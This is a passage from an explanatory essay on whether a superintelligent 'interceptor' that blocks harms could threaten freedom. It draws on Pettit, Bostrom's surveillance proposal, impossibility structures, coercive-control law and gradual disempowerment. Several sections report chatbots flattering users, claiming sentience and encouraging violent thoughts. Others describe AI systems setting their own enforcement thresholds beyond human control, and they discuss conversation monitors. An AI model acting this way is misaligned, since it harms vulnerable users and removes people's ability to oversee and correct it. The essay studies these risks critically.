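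On this account, an interceptor could make everyone unfree without ever jamming a gun. But Pettit objects only to power that the people under it don't control. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he imagines a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with him but does not dominate him, because the man set the terms. Pettit thinks laws can also interfere without dominating if citizens share control over them equally.

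Suppose an interceptor can only jam weapons fired at people. Its rule is public, covers presidents as well as Daniel, and can change only through ordinary lawmaking. Daniel may hate this interceptor, but on Pettit's account it need not dominate him. Now suppose the interceptor sets its own threshold for how serious a harm must be before it steps in. It might block the same shots for ten years, and Daniel would notice no difference. But it would dominate him as the kind master does, because it could decide next week to prevent insults or divorces and nobody could stop it.

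Publishing a rule is therefore not enough. If a superintelligence keeps to its rule only because it wants to, everyone still depends on its goodwill. Something else has to hold it to the rule, such as a physical lack of other powers or people's ability to switch it off. Such a constraint is hard to reconcile with the Sysop Scenario, in which the system had to be too strong for any aggressor to defeat. If a majority can switch the interceptor off, it can do so before persecuting a minority. If nobody can, Pettit's objection applies in full. Constitutions face a milder version of this problem and compromise by making some clauses very hard to amend.

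Critics of Pettit, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, argue that an unused power reduces freedom only as far as its holder is likely to use it. On their view, a superintelligence that was certain to keep to its rule would take away very little freedom. Pettit's defenders can reply that a slave with a perfectly reliable master still has a master. The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a superintelligence's goals would stay the same.

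Pettit is equally concerned about domination by private individuals, and here his account supports the interceptor. Judy Norman's husband could beat her whenever he liked. If an interceptor that people controlled had stopped every blow, she would have gained far more freedom than she lost.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Constant watching might also be needed to survive some future invention. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need materials that are very hard to make. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery.

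His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger than it is today. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. If each tried to destroy a city, and stopping them at the last moment failed one time in a hundred, about 80 would succeed. So it makes sense that the police he imagines intercept anyone who begins to prepare, rather than waiting for the final act.

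Bostrom's sketch "High-tech Panopticon" describes what this might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask the wearer for an explanation or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, watching the whole world would take less than 1% of its economic output.

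Without such a system, a frightened state might turn to early restriction. Bostrom mentions locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. He expects that after a few cities were destroyed, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The month-ahead signal in the earlier example would not meet even that standard, because only 0.09% of its flags were correct.

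Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether the surveillance would be worth having overall. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people guarded and conventional. A world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better one. He later told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

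Bostrom suggests building the system early and leaving it mostly unused, since a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which is risky even if nobody intends to turn the system fully on. Pettit's objection goes further, because people living under the idle system would already be at the mercy of whoever could do so. As a partial remedy, Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can run, and showing each decision-maker only what they need. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. He may be right, but the same reasoning could justify building almost any instrument of control early.

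In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* (2022), Catherine Brewer disputes the premises of the case for worldwide surveillance. She argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, questions whether technological development has to continue, and concludes that such surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. If one person in a billion wanted to cause a catastrophe, there would be only about eight such people. That would greatly weaken the case for watching everyone if each of the eight could destroy one city, but would hardly weaken it if each could kill everybody. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise some people into becoming attackers.

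Bostrom thinks it may be prudent to begin with narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed to own a synthesis machine. This is like locking a cupboard, and it requires far less watching than the freedom tags, but it protects only against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### Four kinds of cost

| Kind of intervention | Whom someone has to watch | What power someone has to hold | How a bad ruler could misuse it |
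|---|---|---|---|
| Standing barrier | Nobody | The power to decide where barriers go | Shut people out of places they have a right to enter |
| Early help | Nobody, if people ask for help themselves; otherwise anyone who might need it | None over people who can refuse | Collect secrets, or manipulate people under the name of help |
| Early restriction | Large numbers of people, often in intimate detail | The power to disarm or detain people who have done nothing | Lock up opponents as predicted criminals |
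| Last-moment interception | Everyone, wherever a covered harm could happen | The power to stop anyone's act instantly | Block escape, protest or resistance |

Early restriction mostly burdens the people it restricts, who know about it and can complain, while last-moment interception places a small burden on everyone, along with a risk of something much worse. If people were confident they could control the interceptor, most would probably prefer it to a system that jailed a thousand harmless people for each attacker. Without that confidence, they might reasonably prefer ordinary police, who miss a great deal but can't be everywhere at once.

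### Laws that nobody can break

Legal scholars have considered a more modest version of the same power. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, Rich (2013) uses the term "impossibility structure" for a government measure that makes a crime practically impossible for everyone, with no finding about any individual. Ordinary law only forbids the crime. An ignition interlock in every new car would be an impossibility structure, but one that a court orders for a convicted drunk driver is not.

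Rich sees large benefits. There are no victims, and nobody goes to prison, which also spares offenders' families. The device treats everyone alike, while police and prosecutors have to choose whom to pursue, sometimes with prejudice. Police also have less reason to stop and question innocent people.

But Rich points out that a known impossibility structure makes a failed attempt much weaker evidence of guilt. Someone with no wish to break the law can stop being careful and rely on the device. If Daniel knows that no gun will fire at a person, he might pull the trigger as a cruel joke. The jammed gun would be good evidence of attempted murder only if he thought it might fire. Rich also worries that police would lose interest in a crime that hardly ever happened, so the few people able to get around the device, probably the most determined, could go unpunished.

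Rich mostly opposes perfect prevention. Elon University's *Michael Rich publishes op-ed in The New York Times* quotes him as accepting it for strict-liability crimes, which people can commit without guilty intent. For most other crimes, he thinks the threat to freedom is too great. He denies that anyone has a right to commit crimes, but he wants to protect "our right to be free in our thoughts".

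This is a strong objection to drugs that suppress violent desires, and a weaker one to jamming a gun after Daniel has made his decision. But even then, an interceptor may have to judge thoughts. If Daniel's brother picks up a gun to defend himself, a rule that no gun fires at a person disarms him too. That does no harm if Daniel also has a gun, but it could be fatal if he has a weapon the rule doesn't cover. To let the brother fire, the interceptor has to work out why he is firing.

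The legal philosopher Roger Brownsword thinks a moral community needs people who do the right thing for the right reasons, and that technology takes away the chance to do so when it makes doing wrong impossible. This resembles the earlier worry about choices whose effects are always blocked, but Brownsword's concern is broader, because it is about governments managing more and more of life in this way. If only murder were made impossible, people would still have plenty of chances to do right.

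More precise AI weakens two older legal objections to such technology: that it catches many innocent people, and that the fear of being watched changes how everyone behaves. Some legal scholars have therefore considered a limited right to violate the law, which would let courts restrict even a device that never made a mistake.

People can also resent a barrier that involves no surveillance. In the 1970s the US government briefly required new cars to have a device that kept them from starting until the driver fastened a seat belt. Rich describes complaints of "Big Brotherism" so strong that Congress forbade the requirement. Drivers objected to a machine overriding their choice in their own cars, even though they lost no privacy. The same people might not have objected to a machine that stopped a murder.

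### Breaking the law for good reasons

Sometimes breaking the law is the right thing to do. Rich's examples are a driver who speeds to get an injured person to hospital and a captain who enters a forbidden port in a storm. A prosecutor can drop such a case, or a court can accept a defence of necessity. But a device can allow such an act only if someone has built in an exception, which other people will then try to abuse.

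Civil disobedience would suffer more, because it often works by provoking an arrest. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, her arrest set off a boycott that helped end segregation on the city's buses. If the bus had physically enforced the rule, she could not have broken it, and the law's cruelty would have been less visible.

A defender of last-moment interception can reply that it should block only grave violence, so it would have left Parks alone because she threatened nobody. This reply works well against the objection from civil disobedience, which is usually non-violent, but some justified lawbreaking is violent. In July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler with a bomb. An interceptor that stopped all killing would have protected him, although it would also have stopped his armies and closed the death camps. If it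 made an exception for killings ordered by a government, it would protect a tyrant from assassination while allowing him to have people killed. The rule therefore has to bind officials at least as strictly as it binds Daniel.

The reply also covers only what the interceptor blocks, not what it sees. A government with access to its cameras could arrest the organisers of a sit-in the night before, even if the interceptor never stopped a protester. To keep civil disobedience possible, the interceptor would have to withhold everything it saw from the police except the violent acts it blocked.

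### Whether safe AI would police human values

A short list of forbidden acts might grow. The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold point out that people often treat each other terribly, so a superintelligence that merely matched human conduct would be dangerous. To be safe, it has to be morally better than its makers. But such a machine might discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group. Price and Vold ask whether anyone is ready to live in "a well-curated moral zoo" under "ethical overlords", who might be so skilful that nobody notices the restrictions.

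They concede that losing the freedom to behave badly can be progress, citing the bans on slavery, child labour in factories and smoking in restaurants. Those examples also show how far a list of forbidden acts can grow. In many countries, voters and their representatives had at least some say in these bans, and could have repealed the smoking ban if it had turned out badly.

However, an agent can have high standards without enforcing them. A doctor can think smoking is foolish without taking cigarettes from strangers, and a superintelligence could disapprove of Daniel's grudge and do nothing about it until he fired. Price and Vold are right that safety requires good values, but whether the machine should enforce those values is a separate decision, which people could keep for themselves.

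### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued publicly about such decisions in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that many people at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. The reported argument, which also supports an interceptor, was that once AI could prevent disasters, or keep people from harming themselves, better than any person, refusing to hand over control would be irrational or even unethical.

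Mills recalled Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions than AI would.

Leaders of rival companies had been speaking against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would take over from humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is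 inevitable." In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports a similar impression from an employee of an unnamed AI lab, who called rule by AI "not my preferred outcome" but saw no alternative.

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He argued that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car. He also accused rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".

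Neither side gave way. The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report, according to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). Castro also quotes Altman calling a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same words Amodei used, so the two men may disagree less than the quarrel suggests.

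Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful for judging an interceptor. A machine that jams guns because a legislature has forbidden shooting people is completing a task, much as a car does when it brakes for a pedestrian, but a machine that chooses which acts to forbid is governing. Even a fixed rule against killing leaves much to interpret, though. The interceptor would have to decide whether the rule covered a shove on a crowded platform or a doctor switching off a ventilator, and decide too fast for any person to check.

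People could still review those decisions afterwards. If the interceptor wrongly jammed a farmer's gun as he shot at a fox, the farmer could complain to a court the next day, and the court could correct how the machine applied the rule. Someone detained for a week because of a wrong prediction can also complain, but a court can't restore the lost time.

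## Harms with no final act to block

Jamming the gun works because Daniel can't shoot his brother without pulling the trigger. That one act comes just before the harm and is clearly wrong, and a machine can stop it. Many serious harms involve no such act. For example, if the brother were a baby in Daniel's care, Daniel could kill him by doing nothing.

| Kind of harm | Example | Why there is no shot to block |
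|---|---|---|
| Repeated small acts | A man checks his partner's phone, chooses her clothes and sulks when she sees friends | Each act seems too minor to justify force |
| Omission | A father doesn't feed his baby | He does nothing that a machine could stop |
| Small contributions by many people | Hundreds of farms pollute a lake | No single farm makes a noticeable difference |
| An act finished long before the harm | A scientist publishes instructions for making a pathogen | Her last act comes years early and may be well meant |
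| Slow institutional change | A government replaces its officials with AI, one office at a time | Each step is legal and may be an improvement |

Suppose the father in the table is drinking heavily and often forgets to feed his daughter. No single missed feed will kill her. An interceptor that waited until her weight was close to the danger point would leave her hungry for weeks. It would then have to feed her, or find someone who would, and do the same the next day. A nurse who visited in the first week could spare her most of that hunger, and the father might be glad of the visit.

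The scientist's final act is uploading her paper, but the harm also requires a reader who decides to use it. If the interceptor blocks the upload, it restricts someone who may only want to help vaccine makers. If it waits, it has to stop every reader who tries to make the pathogen. Suppose 100,000 people read the paper and one in 10,000 tries. If the interceptor fails to stop one attempt in a hundred, there is about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds in getting past it. With a million readers, the chance rises to 63%, and the number of readers keeps growing because nobody can unpublish the paper.

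### Why no single step is the one to block

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases his victim's pain by too little to notice. By the end the victims are in agony, and each torturer has obviously done something terrible. Then the torturers change their method, so that each presses one button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

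Parfit thought that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people. His account of whom to blame is convincing, but it doesn't help an interceptor choose which button to jam, because every torturer does the same thing. Jamming only the last button would make no difference that any victim could feel. The interceptor would have to jam hundreds to give the victims real relief.

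The interceptor could jam all thousand buttons, since nobody has a good reason to press one. It can't block all pollution in the same way, because people pollute to grow food or heat their homes, and a small enough total may do no harm.

In another famous case, one person takes all the steps himself. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so taking the money seems reasonable every time. At setting 1,000 he has ten million dollars and would give it all back to be free of the pain. White (2017) adds that the pain need not be very intense at any moment to ruin his life, because it never stops.

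The man prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on to the top, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn proposes that he choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and keep to it, even though one more step will look attractive when he gets there. Some philosophers think Quinn misdescribed the choice, because a man who can't tell setting 15 from setting 16 directly might still notice a difference by comparing each of them with 0. They may be right about this device, but people rarely compare each small change in their lives with how things were years ago.

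An interceptor could apply Quinn's solution to a group by setting a limit on the total in advance. The exact number would be somewhat arbitrary, but few people think a speed limit is unreasonable just because the choice of 50 over 49 is arbitrary too.

### A deadline that no act marks

A harm can have a last safe moment even if nobody does anything unusual at that moment. Suppose farms around a lake spread fertiliser, and the chemicals take 20 years to seep through the ground to the water. Each year's spreading eventually adds 2 units of pollution to the lake, where it stays. The fish die if the lake goes above 100 units.

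| Years since spreading began | Pollution in the lake | What people see | Highest level the lake will reach if all spreading stops now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Clear water | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | Clear water | 80 |
| 50 | 60 | Slightly cloudy water | 100 |
| 60 | 80 | Some algae in summer | 120 |
| 70 | 100 | The fish are about to die | 140 |

The last safe moment is year 50. The lake is then only slightly cloudy and 40 units below the danger level, but another 40 units are already in the ground. If it takes five years to pass a law and get every farm to obey it, the decision has to come in year 45, when the lake is at 50 units.

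In safe-set terms, the visible margin is still 40 when the safety value reaches zero. The farmers do the same thing in years 49 and 51, so watching them wouldn't reveal the deadline. The trigger has to be a state of affairs, in this case the total pollution in the lake and the ground. A superintelligence might measure that total better than people can, but thinking faster wouldn't help it remove chemicals from the soil, just as quick reactions don't shorten a car's braking distance.

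Waiting for the last safe moment also leads to the harshest intervention. In year 50 the interceptor would have to stop all spreading at once and permanently. If the farms had halved their spreading in year 30, they could have kept spreading for another 40 years before reaching the limit, which would have given them time to find another way to farm.

### How the law handles patterns and omissions

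English law used to deal with domestic abuse mostly as a series of separate incidents, which could hide a pattern of control. Since December 2015, section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* has made the pattern itself a crime. It applies to partners, former partners and relatives in England and Wales. Prosecutors have to prove four things:

1. The defendant behaved in a controlling or coercive way "repeatedly or continuously".
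2. The defendant and the victim were personally connected at the time.
3. The behaviour had a serious effect on the victim.
4. The defendant knew, or ought to have known, that it would.

A serious effect can be fear of violence on at least two occasions, or serious alarm or distress that substantially harms the victim's daily life. The maximum sentence is five years. Defendants can escape conviction if they believed they were acting in the victim's best interests and behaved reasonably, which might protect someone who manages money for a partner with dementia. They can't use that defence if they made the victim fear violence.

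So a court can convict someone who failed to realise what any reasonable person would have realised. It doesn't need to identify one decisive act or find that the defendant meant to cause serious harm.

Stalking law also requires a pattern. Under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, prosecutors must show a "course of conduct", which for one victim means behaviour on at least two occasions. Following someone home once may be innocent, and sending flowers usually is, but the law lets a court consider them together.

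The law relies on duties of care to deal with omissions. In England, a parent who doesn't feed their child commits a crime, but a stranger who walks past a hungry child usually doesn't. In 1918 the Court of Criminal Appeal upheld the murder convictions of Walter Gibbins and his partner, Edith Proctor, for starving his seven-year-old daughter to death. Section 76 doesn't cover how people treat children under 16 in their care, because the Children and Young Persons Act 1933 already does. The 1933 Act punishes wilful neglect that is likely to cause unnecessary suffering or injury to health, so a court can convict even if no injury has occurred.

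An interceptor could use these triggers, but the one in section 76 comes late, because a woman who has twice feared violence has already suffered much of the harm the law is supposed to prevent.

### Whether the coercive control offence works

Police and prosecutors increasingly use the offence, but most reports still don't lead to a charge. The Home Office's *Review of the controlling or coercive behaviour offence* (2021) found that recorded offences rose from 4,246 in 2016/17 to 24,856 in 2019/20. The share leading to a charge fell from 11% in 2017/18 to 6% in 2018/19, although charge rates were also falling for many other crimes. In 2018/19, police closed 85% of cases because of difficulties with evidence, including cases where the victim withdrew. In 2019, 52% of prosecutions with controlling behaviour as the main charge ended in conviction.

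Most victims probably never appear in these figures. Trial survey questions suggested that between 572,000 and 774,000 people aged 16 to 59 experienced such behaviour in 2017/18, though the Home Office warns that the questions need more work. Even at the lower estimate, there would be only about one offence recorded in 2019/20 for every 23 victims in 2017/18.

Charges have risen a great deal since then, from 198 in 2016 to 4,955 in 2024, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Rise in coercive control charges marks a decade of progress*. But West Midlands Police, a large force, recorded 16,036 offences from 2022 to 2025 and charged or summonsed suspects in only 429 cases, or under 3%. The annual number of such cases rose from 43 in 2022 to 191 in 2025. *Evolution of a concept*, by the family lawyers' association Resolution, also describes the law's practical effect as uneven.

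The victim may not see the pattern either. A woman whom the CPS calls Sophia thought she was being "overly dramatic" about a partner who cut her off from her family and turned up wherever she went. She realised his behaviour was a serious crime only after she reported it and saw the list of charges.

Most prosecutions for controlling behaviour also include another offence, such as assault. The Home Office suggests that police may be more likely to notice the control when something else brings them to the house. If so, enforcing a law designed to look beyond single incidents still partly depends on such incidents. The original offence also excluded former partners who no longer lived together, so some abuse after separation went unpunished. After the review, the Home Office announced that it would remove the requirement that former partners live together.

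These figures don't show whether the offence has reduced abuse. Charges could rise because of more abuse, better policing or both, and the 2021 review had too little data for a firm conclusion.

An interceptor that watched everyone would have plenty of evidence, but to find out whether a woman's partner was reading her messages, it would have to read them too, and she might not want that. It would also have to judge what the messages meant, since a question like "Where are you?" can be kind or frightening.

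Blocking individual acts would achieve little. If the interceptor stopped the man from unlocking her phone, he could ask her to show it to him, and she might do so to avoid a row. The interceptor could probably do more by making sure she always had her own money, somewhere to go and a way to contact her family. These wouldn't force her to leave, but they would make it much harder for him to trap her.

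### Conversations with AI systems

Harm can also build up over a long conversation with a chatbot. Here an interceptor would usually block or change the AI's next reply without interfering with the person.

Bajcsy and Fisac gave an early formal account of this in 2024. They treat a conversation as a feedback loop, in which each reply affects what the person does next. In one of their examples, a child whose parents are out asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. The chatbot suggests putting the kernels in a bowl, covering it with a plate and microwaving it for about four minutes, but never mentions that the bowl must be microwave-safe. Every reply sounds helpful, but a metal bowl could start a fire. The chatbot's last chance to prevent this is its final reply before the child presses the button, when the child has asked only how long the popcorn takes.

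Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, used this approach to build working filters for AI agents. They define failure by what happens in the world instead of by what the AI writes. For example, a shopping assistant fails if its purchases push the user's bank balance below a month's living costs, even if every purchase looked sensible. Like the racing filters, theirs correct risky actions instead of just refusing them, because an AI that refuses to steer a car towards safety will crash it. In simulations of driving and online shopping, filters trained on outcomes were more accurate than filters that judged the text, and they didn't make the agents worse at their tasks.

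A person's state of mind is harder to measure than a bank balance, and the most worrying reports about chatbots concern people who gradually lost touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery or excessive agreement, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

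The study included only people who had come to harm, so it can't show how often this happens. It also can't show whether talk of love and sentience kept people chatting or long chats led to such talk. *AI Psychosis* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism, in which individually harmless replies can add up to a pattern of reinforcement, and recommends monitoring the whole conversation.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), an experiment by many of the same researchers, gives better evidence that conversation length matters. It replayed parts of these real conversations to newer AI models and scored the replies. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with a short history and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added. Not every conversation had that many earlier messages, so the two figures may not cover quite the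 same cases. Still, a safety test that used only short conversations would probably have made the models look safer than they were.

Newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 endorsed or encouraged delusions far less than the older GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did worse than the still older GPT-4 Turbo. All the models showed some of the harmful behaviour.

Severe cases seem to be rare among ordinary users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so that is still a lot of conversations. Some users had the AI write their romantic messages word for word over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. A few users who sent AI-written messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't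 me".

People tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than the others, so complaints are a poor trigger for an interceptor. Like Quinn's self-torturer, these people may have liked each step but not where the steps led. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they would have missed harm that built up over several months of separate chats.

An interceptor can do more here than in a marriage, because it can read the whole conversation and respond in small steps. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor called TrajSafe that follows a conversation and advises the AI. It can leave the conversation alone, suggest a small safety addition, ask about the user's intentions, change the subject or recommend refusing. The researchers trained it to choose among these responses because a monitor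 that steps in too often makes the AI useless. Somebody still has to decide when a conversation has gone too far, which is difficult because a woman who spends three months writing love letters with a chatbot, for example, might be losing touch with reality or finishing a novel.

### Gradual disempowerment

Slow institutional change could do far more damage than any one conversation. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI seizing power.

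They point out that governments and companies serve people partly because voters and customers put pressure on them, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need is easy to overlook because it has always been there. Even a dictator needs police officers who are willing to carry out orders. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and policed the streets, a government could ignore its citizens with far fewer consequences. Governments that live on oil revenue already have less reason to listen to their citizens, because they don't need their taxes.

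Nobody has to want this outcome. A company that insists on human decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Losses in one area then spread to others. If people lose their wages and live on government payments, for example, the government gains power over them, and they lose the economic power they had to influence it. Meanwhile, each AI system may be doing exactly what its owner asked, and most people may feel better off because the economy is growing and crime is falling.

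A last-moment intervention would have no single act to block. Like one press of a harmless torturer's button, replacing one accountant with AI does no noticeable harm, and it brings a reward, as each step up the self-torturer's dial does. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise treats gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, among other measures. But they list the tipping points as an open research question, so nobody yet knows what level should trigger action.

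A superintelligent interceptor might even contribute to the problem. If it prevented every murder, a state would need far fewer human police, so there would be fewer officers who could refuse a tyrant's orders.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, is not convinced that everyone would lose control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that people would still own the companies and so receive the income from AI. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages. The leaders of a few countries and companies could also ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and agree to stop the process. He thinks the most convincing versions of this scenario either depend on AI with the wrong goals or end with a few people holding all the power and everyone else losing control.

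Defenders of the theory reply that owning something in name isn't the same as controlling it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends them. One response is that kings didn't lose that power unnoticed, since Charles I lost a civil war and was executed.

Davidson also suggests that because the process is gradual, people can respond to problems as they emerge, with better knowledge and help from AI. This is close to the argument for waiting until Friday. As the lake example shows, slow change gives people time only if the warning signs come before the last safe moment. In this case, people would also be losing their ability to respond. The farmers in year 50 could still stop spreading fertiliser within five years, but a population with little influence left might need decades to change course, or be unable to.

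Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios show societies declining without serious resistance. They include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People who expected to lose their jobs or their votes might organise long before it happened, and he thinks the fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives. This makes a smooth, unnoticed decline less likely, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the harm, since the fight could be violent. It also means that an interceptor couldn't find the last safe moment just by extending present trends. It would have to predict how millions of people would react, including to its own warnings.

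### What the interceptor loses

Daniel either pulls the trigger or doesn't, so there is little to argue about when the interceptor jams his gun. For the lake, the marriage and the conversation, someone has to choose a threshold, and the people it restricts will have reasons to want a different one. Even if a machine does the measuring, choosing the threshold is the kind of governing that Amodei said should stay with people.

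The intervention also has to last longer when there is no final act to block. Jamming Daniel's gun interferes with him for a second, and he can then go home or go to court. The baby needs food every day for years, and the farms must permanently change how they work.

Finally, the interceptor can no longer prove intent by letting the person act. Daniel's attempt shows what he meant to do, but a farmer who spreads fertiliser in year 51 means only to grow wheat, and the father who forgets to feed his baby may love her. Section 76 partly avoids the problem with a test of what the defendant ought to have known. That may be a fair standard for a jury that has heard both sides, but a weak basis for a machine to overrule someone on the spot. A fertiliser limit for every farm doesn't require proof of what any farmer intended.
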